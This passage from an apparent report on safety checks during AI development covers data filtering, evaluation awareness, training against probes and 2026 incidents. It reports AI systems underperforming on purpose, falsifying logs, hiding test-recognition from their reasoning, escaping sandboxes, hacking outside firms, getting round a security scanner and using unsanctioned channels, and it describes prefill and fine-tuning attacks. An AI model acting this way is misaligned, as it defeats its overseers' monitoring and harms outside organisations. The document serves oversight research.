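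O'Brien and colleagues suggest why filtering helped here but backfired for Maini and colleagues. Detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, and a model that wasn't trained on them can't easily infer what they contain. A tendency such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crime needs no precise knowledge, so a model can learn it from almost any text. The model may even need examples of bad behaviour to learn what to avoid.

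They also tested several models that Maini and colleagues had released. Variants of a filtered model did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones, and prompts containing a series of examples could get past their safeguards. The advantage that Maini and colleagues found after mathematics training may therefore not hold against someone trying to remove the safeguards.

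### Unsafe answers from safe data

Even knowledge can sometimes survive filtering, because a model can combine harmless facts. Li, Tang and colleagues showed this in an artificial world of drugs and their effects. A sentence such as "drug B leads to heart failure" is a useful warning, but the same fact is dangerous as an answer to someone who wants to cause heart failure. The researchers removed every text that started from a harmful effect and named a drug that causes it, kept the warnings, and trained a small model on the remaining texts.

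After safety training, the model refused direct requests for a harmful drug. When an attacker supplied the first word of the answer, it gave a harmful answer 30.6% of the time, and after harmless fine-tuning it did so 43.2% of the time. When the dangerous texts were rewritten as warnings instead of removed, the model learned to reverse the warnings, and the rates were higher, at 43% and 62%. Removing every mention of a harmful effect reduced both rates almost to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

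The artificial example exaggerates the problem, since reversing one sentence is much easier than working out how to grow a dangerous virus. It also exaggerates how much a model loses through thorough filtering, because harmful effects make up a large part of what there is to know in the example. O'Brien and colleagues removed most text about biological threats without a measurable loss elsewhere. A developer is more likely to face the example's choice when filtering common knowledge with both good and bad uses, such as how medicines interact or how computer networks work.

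Li, Tang and colleagues propose a different remedy, Safety Reflection Pretraining. They divide the training text into passages of up to about 100 words, and a small classifier adds a verdict of safe or unsafe after each one. An unsafe verdict also includes the type of harm and comes with a marker for the model to stop writing. The model learns to produce these verdicts as part of ordinary text, and post-training maintains this behavior. In the artificial world, the method reduced the two attack rates to 7.6% and 2.2%, with 75% accuracy on safe questions.

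The researchers also tried it on real text, using models with 1.7 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens. They compared a model that learned the verdicts throughout training with one that learned them only in post-training. The first recognised 91.2% of unsafe answers and the second 80.4%, although the first also raised slightly more false alarms. Both withstood fine-tuning on harmless examples. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the model that had learned the verdicts only in post-training soon lost the habit, while the other mostly kept it.

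This comparison is closely relevant to persistence because both models learned the same habit, but at different times. It shows that a useful habit can last longer if it starts in pretraining, which makes it more plausible that a bad one would too. As in the experiment by Sam and colleagues, though, the model that started learning the habit earlier also had far more training on it.

The protection works only while the developer controls the model. Before each fine-tuning run, the researchers mixed about 30 of their own safety examples into the customer's data. They also made every answer begin with a verdict. These measures reduced the share of harmful requests the model complied with after fine-tuning on harmful examples from 79.5% to 7%. Anyone who downloads published weights can leave out both measures, so the method protects open models much less than the filtering by O'Brien and colleagues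 does.

The benefit of starting in pretraining may also shrink as models grow. Li, Tang and colleagues tested models from 135 million to 4 billion weights and found that starting in pretraining helped at every size. However, larger models that learned the verdicts only in post-training got better at them quickly. The researchers suggest that a large model might need the verdicts only in the later part of pretraining.

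### What to check before post-training

Developers have the clearest reason to check early when the concern is dangerous specialised knowledge. They need to search pretraining and mid-training data for it before the model trains on that data, because the post-training safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues tested hid the knowledge without removing it. The check matters most for a developer that plans to publish the weights, because a developer that keeps them private can also monitor requests and refuse to fine-tune the model on suspicious data.

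Reviewers checking for harmful tendencies should look at what models can learn about harm from the data, as well as how much harmful text the data contains. A review that only counted toxic documents would have rated the safe-only data best, even though that data made models less safe in two experiments. Maini and colleagues recommend publishing a report card for each dataset, showing how much text falls at each level of harm and how often particular subjects appear. A more useful card would also show how much of the data explains why something is harmful or demonstrates a refusal.

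Developers also have good reason to test the base model before its safety training. Maini and colleagues' models were easy to tell apart at that stage, but afterwards they all looked safe until someone fine-tuned them again. However, a base model's raw score can mislead. The model trained on 10% toxic data would have looked worse than the clean one, even though it was easier to correct.

A better test of a checkpoint would include giving a copy some standard safety training, fine-tuning it on something harmless, and then measuring how often it answers harmful requests. For the models of Sam and colleagues, fine-tuning took less than 16 chip-hours and pretraining roughly 5,000, so this trial would add well under 1% to the computing. If the fault came back, the developer could still change the data for the rest of the run. Results from the models that received safety data only after 60% of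 pretraining suggest that such a change can help quite late.

None of these experiments supports testing every checkpoint, or stopping a run because a base model writes something offensive. They don't cover faults that begin in post-training, such as GPT‑4o's flattery or GPT‑6.1 Astra's tendency to exceed its permissions. The largest model in these studies had 6.9 billion weights, less than 2% as many as the largest K2-Horizon model, and none of the tests involved an agent working on a long task. A developer of a much larger model would need to run its own trial repairs before relying on these results.

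## Whether repeated checking weakens the check

A test can lose its value when a developer runs it on checkpoints throughout training. The developer has many scores to choose from and may pick a checkpoint that was merely lucky, or it may train the model towards the test. Running a test doesn't change the model's weights, so the model can't learn from it directly, but it may learn elsewhere in training to recognise tests and behave differently in them.

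### Choosing the luckiest checkpoint

Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints and gives each one 200 prompts designed to bring out harmful answers. Every checkpoint really fails 2% of the time, so it will have four failures on average, but some will do better by luck. The chance that a particular checkpoint has no failures or only one is:

**0.98^200 + 200 × 0.02 × 0.98^199 ≈ 0.089**

The chance that none of the 20 checkpoints does this well is 0.911^20, or about 15%, so there is an 85% chance that the best-looking one shows at most one failure. Its measured failure rate is then 0.5% or lower, which makes it appear at least four times safer than it is. A developer that released it for that reason would have gained nothing, because the other 19 are equally safe.

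Larger tests reduce the illusion:

| Prompts per checkpoint | Typical failure rate of the best-looking checkpoint | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.4% | 2% |
| 2,000 | 1.4% | 2% |
| 20,000 | 1.8% | 2% |

The example assumes that luck affects each checkpoint separately. In practice, neighbouring checkpoints tend to fail on the same prompts, which makes the effect smaller. Real checkpoints also differ in safety, so the one with the best score will often be somewhat safer than the rest. Even then, its score will on average make it look safer than it is.

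### Training towards the test

Goodhart's law is the idea that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target. Weidinger and colleagues apply this to safety evaluations. If developers often run a test to track their progress, they start trying to improve the score, and the test becomes a target even if nobody intended it to.

Suppose users put a model in 100 equally common kinds of situation that can lead it to lie, and it lies 5% of the time in each. The developer's honesty test covers ten of them. After seeing the failures, the team adds training examples for those ten and cuts the rate there to 0.5%. The test now shows a tenfold improvement, but if the training has no effect on the other 90, the rate in real use falls only from 5% to 4.55%.

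The training might instead have made the model more honest everywhere. The test can't show whether this happened, because it covers only situations the team trained on. There is similar doubt about how to interpret the K2 Team's 24-point gain on the command-line test.

A team can fit a model to a test without copying any of its questions. If it tries several data mixtures and keeps the one with the best safety score, it is selecting for performance on that test, just as the developer with 20 checkpoints was. The effect is strongest when the developer uses the check as a reward, because every training step pushes the model toward whatever raises the score.

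### Learning to recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it expects a test will get a good score that is weak evidence of how it treats users.

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published an early measurement of how often a model's written reasoning described an alignment test as such. They followed o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, through part of the reinforcement learning (RL) used to improve its abilities, before any safety training. The share of its responses to alignment tests that included such a description rose from 2% at the start of that period to 20.6% at the end, although the training included no alignment tasks.

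OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examines the change more closely and defines metagaming as reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the task's scenario. For example, an agent asked to fix some code might wonder whether hidden tests will run afterwards. Metagaming increased on tests of ability as well as alignment, in one case even though the reasoning had not become longer. More recent RL runs show the same trend. OpenAI thinks metagaming may help models earn high rewards on many tasks, so ordinary training could produce it even if the developer never reused a safety test.

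Researchers can use public checkpoints to trace test recognition through a whole training process. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) ran 444 safety prompts eight times each on checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. At the end of pretraining, about 1.2% of the model's chains of thought (its written reasoning) mentioned a possible test. Fine-tuning on example answers raised the rate sharply. Training on pairs of better and worse answers reduced it, and reinforcement learning increased it again, by about 1.5 times on average.

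Much of the first increase probably came from the example answers in the training data. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, had written them, and 21% of those the researchers examined mentioned being tested. In the next stage, only 8% of the preferred answers did. A developer could therefore reduce some of this behaviour by reviewing its training examples, though what the model learns from RL would be harder to remove. Bharadwaj and Kirk caution that leading companies train their models quite differently, so the pattern may not hold for them.

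### How well models recognise tests in 2026

Models are also good at recognising tests when someone asks them to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which ones came from evaluations. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest, and the newest model from each of three companies scored higher than that company's older ones.

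The result measures a model's ability to recognize tests, which the model may not use unless asked. The result also depends on the method. A set of questions that works well for one model can do little better than chance on another, and scores vary with which model produced the real-use records. A developer comparing test recognition across checkpoints would need to use the same records each time and make sure the questions still suited each checkpoint.

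Counts of models' spontaneous remarks about tests vary even more. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The forum review *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that the same model made them only 10% to 15% of the time in behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, notes that Anthropic's measure showed an increase over recent models, while data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, showed the opposite. A single percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

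### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The evidence is mixed on how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which altering a model's internal sense of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change depended on the model. In work by Apollo Research and OpenAI, adding or removing remarks about tests in the chain of thought changed how often models acted covertly. A later study of open-weight reasoning models found that similar changes had small effects at most.

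A model's response also depends on what it thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates reasoning that treats a request as a test of ability from reasoning that treats it as a test of boundaries. Qwen3-32B, an open model, complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first case. If a developer counts both as "evaluation awareness", opposite effects could partly cancel out.

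A model's remarks about being tested could have a large effect on its safety score if they became common. A study by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which Bharadwaj and Kirk built on, found such remarks in about 3% to 6% of responses. Models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those responses than in the others. A rough calculation using the top of both ranges gives an increase of only about 1 point in the overall refusal rate. If 80% of responses contained such remarks and the difference were still 18 points, the increase would be more than 14 points.

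This calculation probably overstates the effect, because the prompts that look most like tests also tend to be ones that models would refuse anyway. Bharadwaj and Kirk therefore compared different responses to the same prompt. The extra refusals generally grew during RL, but the results varied widely between checkpoints.

Test recognition can also make a model look less capable. In one of OpenAI's tests, o3 learned that a high score would block its deployment. Between the end of the RL run and release, the share of responses with metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. When OpenAI reversed the rule for an earlier part of training, so that a low score would block deployment, the rise in test recognition disappeared.

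A model's written reasoning may not show all of this. In a test that tempts a model to falsify a log, o3's metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of the RL run and release, and its misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about the test. OpenAI said it was still working on a way to tell these apart.

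Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant test awareness and reasoning about grading, which it did not always put into words. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary, the earlier Claude Mythos Preview showed internal signs of suspecting a test in about 29% of records from the main behavioural tests. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.8's reasoning about grading had only modest effects on its behaviour, but considered the trend worth watching.

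This gives developers one more reason to test before RL. A checkpoint that rarely mentions being tested provides a baseline for later ones. If misbehaviour then falls as test recognition rises, the improvement needs a closer look. The comparison alone can't show whether test recognition caused the drop, because the checkpoints also differ in their abilities and habits.

### Training a model against a probe

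Internal checks might seem to avoid these problems, since a probe measures the model's internal activity instead of relying on its words. Some researchers also want to use probes in training, because a model can produce answers that look good without having the intended motives. Training with a dishonesty probe could penalise lies that a human grader would miss.

Training against a probe could teach the model to lower the probe's reading without becoming more honest, because training reinforces any change that reduces the penalty. The developer would then still have a dishonest model and have lost a way to detect it. In 2025, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique". Neel Nanda, who led the grokking study, argued in 2026 that it is reasonable to research how to use a model's internals in training. Two papers from 2026 found that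 such training could work in the settings they tested.

#### Features as Rewards

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tried to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. They used Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion weights, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, searched the web and labelled claims as supported or not. The researchers then trained probes to predict these labels from Gemma's internal activity.

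When a probe flags a claim, the system prompts the model to keep, retract or correct it. During RL, further probes score the response, and the model learns from that score. These reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model as it processes text from the model being trained. Training can't alter the copy's weights, so the model being trained can affect the score only through what it writes.

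The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Most of that reduction came from correcting answers as the model wrote them:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Putting corrections into the answer, which made the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| Resolving the flagged claims themselves | 13 |
| The trained model hallucinating less without any corrections | 10 |

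The system also generated 32 possible corrections for each flagged claim and used the probes to choose one, so the 10-point gain is the best measure of how much training changed the model's unaided answers. The model made about as many factual claims as before, so it hadn't improved simply by saying less. It also did about as well on standard tests.

The reward probes were still useful for choosing corrections when the researchers ran them on the trained model. A separate set of probes, which flags claims and was not used in the reward, also still worked, though it caught only 56% of the hallucinations. Scoring 300 training steps with probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

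Prasad and colleagues think learning to make good corrections was easier for the model than learning to fool the probes. They accept that more training could change this, and the main RL run lasted only 360 steps. Gemini both labelled the training data and judged the results, so the model could have learned some of Gemini's mistakes without being penalized for them. The researchers checked samples by hand to reduce this risk. They studied only factual accuracy, and this kind of training may improve accuracy more easily than it reduces a tendency to deceive.

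#### Updating the probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, reports a harder test. Its probes read the model being trained, whose activity changes at every step. The experiments on reducing harmful answers used a version of Llama 3 with its refusals removed and a Mistral model that had never learned to refuse. The experiments on honesty used Qwen3-14B.

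At each step, the model wrote answers and the probes scored its activity. For a probe's score z, where a positive number indicates harm or dishonesty, the penalty on each token was:

**penalty = max(0, 1 + z)**

The penalty is 1.5 for a score of 0.5 and zero for a score of −1 or lower. A second penalty discouraged large changes from the model's original behaviour on harmless requests. The researchers either kept the probes fixed throughout training or refitted them to the model's current activity after each step.

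The penalty from the unchanged probes fell to zero, but the models' harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40. A developer relying on those probes would have wrongly thought it had solved the problem. With updated probes, harmful answers became much less common. Honesty under pressure rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type and number of probes, with almost no loss of general ability.

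The researchers then trained new probes from scratch to test whether probes could still read the finished models. The new probes scored 0.85 to 0.90 at separating harmful from harmless examples, on the same kind of scale that Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues used. That was about the same as the 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models. For dishonesty, the new probes scored 0.98 to 0.99.

The researchers fitted and tested the new probes mainly on collections of labelled answers, so the probes' scores show that the models still represented harm and dishonesty, but are weaker evidence that a probe would catch a model lying of its own accord. The models had 7 to 14 billion weights, and the researchers leave open what would happen under stronger training pressure. They also didn't test attacks designed to defeat this kind of training.

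The penalty also didn't specify what a good answer looks like. When asked for instructions to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas as a "bomb dish". Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the selected models' responses to harmful requests, and many of the other responses were broken text. The honesty training didn't have this problem, and the answers after it remained coherent.

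The papers weaken the case for a complete ban on training with probes, but support a narrower rule. Once a developer has trained a model against a probe, it shouldn't count a good reading from that probe as evidence of safety. The developer needs separate tests of behaviour and new probes. Building those probes requires labelled examples of the fault, which may be hard to find if the fault is rare or unfamiliar.

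### Keeping tests out of training

Weidinger and colleagues recommend separate tests for development and assurance. Development tests help the model's builders improve it, so they can run these tests as often as they like and study every failure. Assurance tests are used to decide whether the model is safe enough. The builders shouldn't see these tests or be able to work out what is in them, and different people should run them. An independent organisation could run them, which would add credibility and make the tests easier to keep secret.

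Keeping the two sets of tests separate costs money and slows repairs. Somebody has to write and maintain both sets, and good questions on specialised subjects are expensive. If an assurance test reveals a fault, the builders need enough information to fix it, but each detail they receive makes the test less independent. Both sets may also miss the same faults, for instance if both teams think of dishonesty only as making false statements.

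A held-out check applies the same idea on a smaller scale. A developer chooses a checkpoint using one set of prompts and reports its score on another. In the example with 20 checkpoints, the lucky one would have only a 9% chance of again showing at most one failure on 200 new prompts. The probe study from Zurich and Tübingen used scores on 100 prompts to choose checkpoints and 40 prompts from a different collection to test them. Forty prompts can reveal a large difference in safety but not a rare failure.

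Held-out checks also become weaker when repeated. Suppose a developer may release a model if it fails on at most one of 200 held-out prompts. A model that fails 2% of the time has a 9% chance of passing. If the developer draws new prompts after each failed attempt and makes a small change that doesn't improve safety, the model has a 61% chance of passing within ten attempts. New prompts alone don't prevent this, so the developer also has to limit the number of attempts or make the standard stricter with each one, and publish the number of attempts it made.

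Fresh tests cover problems that the old ones missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described failures that staff noticed while using a long-running model and that existing tests had not captured. The company paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and restored limited access after improving the model and its monitoring. Such tests are realistic because they come from actual use, but they can be written only after something has gone wrong. They also become development tests as soon as the company trains the model to pass them.

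Changing the tests makes trends harder to follow. If a new model scores better on a new test than its predecessor did on an old one, the new test may be easier. A developer can compare the models by running both tests on both of them, but this adds work each time the tests change.

Another remedy is to hide the chain of thought from automated graders during RL, which OpenAI proposed in September 2026, according to The Indian Express. If a grader penalises a model for writing that it plans to cheat, the model may stop writing this down but still cheat. Hiding the reasoning from the grader could let the developer keep using it as a separate check. However, the grader loses useful evidence and may reward a correct answer that the model reached by cheating. Even without direct pressure from graders, the reasoning may leave out what matters. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found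 almost no remarks about being tested in most of the open models it studied, and warns that monitoring a model's output will miss any awareness the model doesn't express.

OpenAI also proposed tracking whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further progress. A threshold would force a developer to investigate a sharp rise instead of just reporting it, but it would also create a new target. If the developer measured only the model's written remarks about being tested and trained the model until they became rare, it might stay within the threshold while the model recognised tests as often as before. Measuring the model's internals and running experiments that suppress test recognition, as Anthropic tried with Claude Opus 4.6, would make this mistake less likely.

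Keeping a test secret doesn't stop a model from recognising it as a test, so developers also need more realistic tests. Of the five sets of prompts that Bharadwaj and Kirk used, the one with the most realistic detail produced the fewest remarks about being tested. *EvalDetectBench* lets a developer measure how recognisable a test is before relying on it. Realistic tests take longer to build, though, and their designers have to keep improving them as models get better at recognising tests.

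## Risks before release, and reviews at each stage

Even a realistic test of the release candidate can prevent only the harm that would come after release. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that companies and outside testers, including METR, were focusing too much on testing just before release. Testing before sale makes sense for cars, toys and medical devices because they mainly endanger their users, but a powerful AI model can also endanger the public while it is still inside the company.

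METR worried that someone could steal the model's weights, that employees could secretly misuse the model, or that the model could pursue goals nobody intended during training or when staff use it. It might, for example, sabotage research or copy its own weights to outside computers.

Theft is the hardest of these to undo. A company can end misuse by switching a model off, but a thief can take a trained model's weights even if nobody is running it. Capability tests can show how much protection the weights need, but only good security can prevent theft. METR therefore wants developers to forecast what a model will be able to do, and to secure their existing weights before they train anything more powerful. It says they should at least test for dangerous capabilities before staff use a model widely. It also asks for monitoring inside the company, stronger protection for whistleblowers and public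 disclosure of dangerous capabilities. METR still considers tests before release necessary.

Observer's commentary *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that development should continue at full speed, with a strict check before a model reaches the market. It compares AI companies to drug laboratories, which routinely develop hazardous compounds but can't send them to pharmacies without safety tests. METR instead compares AI to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which researchers have to secure long before anyone uses them. The drug comparison works only if a model can't affect the outside world from inside the laboratory, but an AI agent in training runs programs on computers that may have a route to the internet.

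### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' cyber skills, some of them escaped their sandbox (an isolated environment for running untrusted programs) and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked.

Other companies had similar problems. Anthropic announced in July that Claude models had hacked into three companies during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, and it disclosed a fourth incident on September 9, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Meta's models also reached real organisations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

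While OpenAI was using a new long-running model internally, the model took a series of steps to get around a security scanner, a goal that appeared in its reasoning. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so a system that approved actions one at a time could miss their combined effect. OpenAI paused internal use of the model. Then, on September 20, a model in training exploited a faulty network setting and gained limited access to the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, says OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

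| Incident | Stage | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Evaluation | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, disclosed in July and September | Evaluation | Models hacked into outside systems on four occasions |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Staff use | The model got round a security scanner |
| OpenAI, September 20 | Training | A model reached the internet |

These incidents strongly support METR's third concern, because models did things their developers hadn't authorised and outsiders suffered some of the consequences, with no customer involved. They provide no direct evidence about the other two, stolen weights and employees misusing a model, so the case for worrying about those risks still rests on the value of the models and on experience with other secrets. None of the incidents involved a model copying its own weights out of a company.

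METR had also complained that the public learns too little about what happens inside AI companies. The Business Times reports that OpenAI's agents used more than ten previously undisclosed websites for unsanctioned communication earlier in the year. Agents also took over a German website in the spring, and company officials knew for weeks without announcing it. Far more incidents may therefore have happened than are publicly known.

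### Containment before testing

Most of the known incidents happened during tests, which complicates METR's case for testing earlier. To find out whether a model can hack into a network, testers have to give it tools and a network to attack, and they often remove its refusals. Running this test on ten checkpoints instead of only on the finished version gives a possibly dangerous model ten times as many opportunities to escape.

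Suppose each run of a test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an agent out. Over 500 runs, the chance that at least one agent gets out is:

**1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%**

If the developer adds a second barrier that stops 95% of escapes, the chance falls to about 2.5%. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the barriers fail for unrelated reasons. If one wrong setting opens both, the second adds very little protection.

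Handing the tests to an outside organisation doesn't remove the danger. In October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an inquiry into an incident of its own, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on).

Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored internal coding agents and the most advanced RL runs, which it considered the riskiest. It didn't monitor every test or training run that used tools. It has since required monitoring for all RL training and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT‑5.6 Sol. For Astra, the rule covers any use of the model with tools.

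OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident to test whether the new monitoring would have helped. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in the replay, the monitoring raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. That would have left plenty of time to stop them. But OpenAI already knew what had happened when it improved the system, so this was an easy test.

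The September incident was a fairer test, because nobody knew about it in advance. The monitoring system flagged the model's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. This is good evidence that OpenAI could detect such a breach quickly, though the model had already got online. OpenAI has also built a central control that can stop a research job's model from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家. The control works on the machines that run the models, so research teams don't each have to add their own off switch.

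Fast detection helps only if a model can't do serious damage before someone responds. If the alarm took 15 minutes, a person took three more to open it and a decision took perhaps another ten, an agent would have nearly half an hour before anyone intervened. OpenAI's barriers therefore have to hold for at least that long.

A developer can first test a sandbox by having an older model attack it, but a newer model may find a way out that the older one missed. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends repeated attacks using checkpoints from its most advanced training runs, after a safety analysis. This is partly circular, since the developer has to run the new model to learn whether it is safe to run. Starting with weaker checkpoints and disconnecting the system from the internet makes the first attacks less dangerous.

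AISI, which tests AI models for the British government, takes a similar view in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on October 12, 2026. The paper says that rapid progress has overtaken several of the practices used to manage risk, especially because risks now emerge earlier, during development. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but AISI was well placed to make it after three years of testing advanced models. AISI hopes to work with developers on good practice that could later become formal technical standards. It doesn't want to impose requirements on them.

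### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already covered development in 2025. It requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability, and during development too for a model that reaches the "Critical" level, whatever the company plans to do with it. The July incident happened before OpenAI had placed any model at the Critical level, so safeguards that began at that level would have come too late to prevent it.

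OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposes a different trigger. The company now believes developers should have to prepare structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run, meaning a run with one of the most advanced models. It would like these documents to become full safety cases, but admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only RL training, not use of a model by staff or the public.

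A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the process in more detail:

1. The training team writes a safety case covering the model's alignment training, its containment and the monitoring of the run.
2. A colleague writes a dissent report, which looks for weaknesses in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk.
3. The training team replies to the dissent.
4. Senior leaders review the case. They include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the run.

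For alignment training, the team should use agents to find and repair faulty RL tasks, have people check the training data, and adjust graders so that cheating doesn't earn a high score. For containment, it should test both the sandbox and the computers that host it. It should also keep a tamper-proof record of everything the agents do, because a capable agent might otherwise delete evidence needed for later investigations.

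Under the guidelines, monitoring should have high recall on known types of misbehaviour, which means that it catches a large share of those cases. Higher recall usually brings more false alarms. A new type of misbehaviour could still get past the monitors, because the guidelines only cover recall on known types.

A training run can stop even after the company's leaders have approved it. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically, so that training doesn't continue just because the person on call is asleep. The company should also have a plan ready to pause every affected run at once if someone discovers a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new security hole.

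Giving each leader a veto makes approval harder than a majority vote would. If three reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of noticing a fatal weakness, a majority vote would stop the run half the time, while individual vetoes would stop it 87.5% of the time. In practice, the reviewers all read a document by the same team, so they may all miss the same thing. The dissent report is meant to reduce that risk, but the guidelines would work better if its writer had no stake in the run.

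The leaders responsible for a run are also accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI wants this to count in their performance reviews. Internal overseers, including the board's Safety and Security Committee, should be able to read the safety case, and auditors should have enough access to check it.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* also calls for developers to be able to trace everything they have used a misaligned model for, including writing training data and grading other models. For example, switching off a model that exaggerates its results doesn't repair a later model that it graded.

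OpenAI recommends that, after a serious incident, researchers repeat parts of the training with selected changes to find the cause. It says it should publish the results and tell affected outsiders as soon as possible. The company was still putting these recommendations into practice when it published them.

### Three stages, two reviews

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) extends the reviews beyond training. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. At each stage, reviewers consider whether the safeguards together are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access.

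| Stage | What the model can reach | Safeguards that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Sandboxes with no live internet | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | The wider internet, Slack messages, code and internal systems | Alignment, controls on the system and monitoring |
| External deployment | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment and controls on the system |

During research, OpenAI assumes that it can't yet rely on the model to behave well. It restricts what each sandbox can do, runs the work on virtual machines and disconnects the whole group of computers from the internet. It also has teams of its strongest models look for ways out and try to contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

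The review before internal use is harder, because staff will then give the model access it did not have in the sandbox. Reviewers need evidence that the model stays within its permissions when it could easily exceed them. Good behaviour in the sandbox is not enough, because it may only show that the sandbox was secure. OpenAI says that at this stage it concentrates on attempts to get round security restrictions, leak data or send sensitive information to unauthorised places.

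Reviewers also examine monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. If monitorability has fallen since the last checkpoint, a low number of alerts is weaker evidence that the model is behaving safely.

Training a model without internet access makes the first stage safer but less realistic. The model may first encounter live websites and real colleagues' messages when staff begin to use it, so some faults will probably appear only then. A company could limit the damage by starting with a few staff and few permissions, then expanding access gradually, much as Shevlane and colleagues recommended for public release.

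This scheme is stronger than the 2025 rule in one respect, because a model goes through a review even if nobody has classed it as Critical. But OpenAI says only that its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, "may" review the decisions, with oversight from the board's committee. The same panel advised under the 2025 framework, where the company's leaders could reject its advice.

### Anthropic's practice

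Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model during training. It also monitored its staff's use of Claude Opus 5 before judging how often the model misbehaved. Both practices produce evidence before release, though monitoring begins only once staff are using the model. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that Anthropic withheld Mythos because of cybersecurity risks, and objects that the public was relying on the discretion of a few executives.

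Anthropic's general safety rules have become less strict about pausing development. In February 2026, the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy around regular risk reports and published plans for improving safety. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped an earlier promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Reviewers can still recommend stopping under such a policy, but the decision depends partly on what other companies are doing.

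In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting independent evaluators work inside AI companies to verify safety practices, report incidents and follow models during development. Observer reports that Anthropic has begun to do this, for example by having outsiders evaluate its latest model before release.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic had promised its evaluators the same access as its employees, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge.

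| Evaluator | First assessment | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect it | Needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what staff say |
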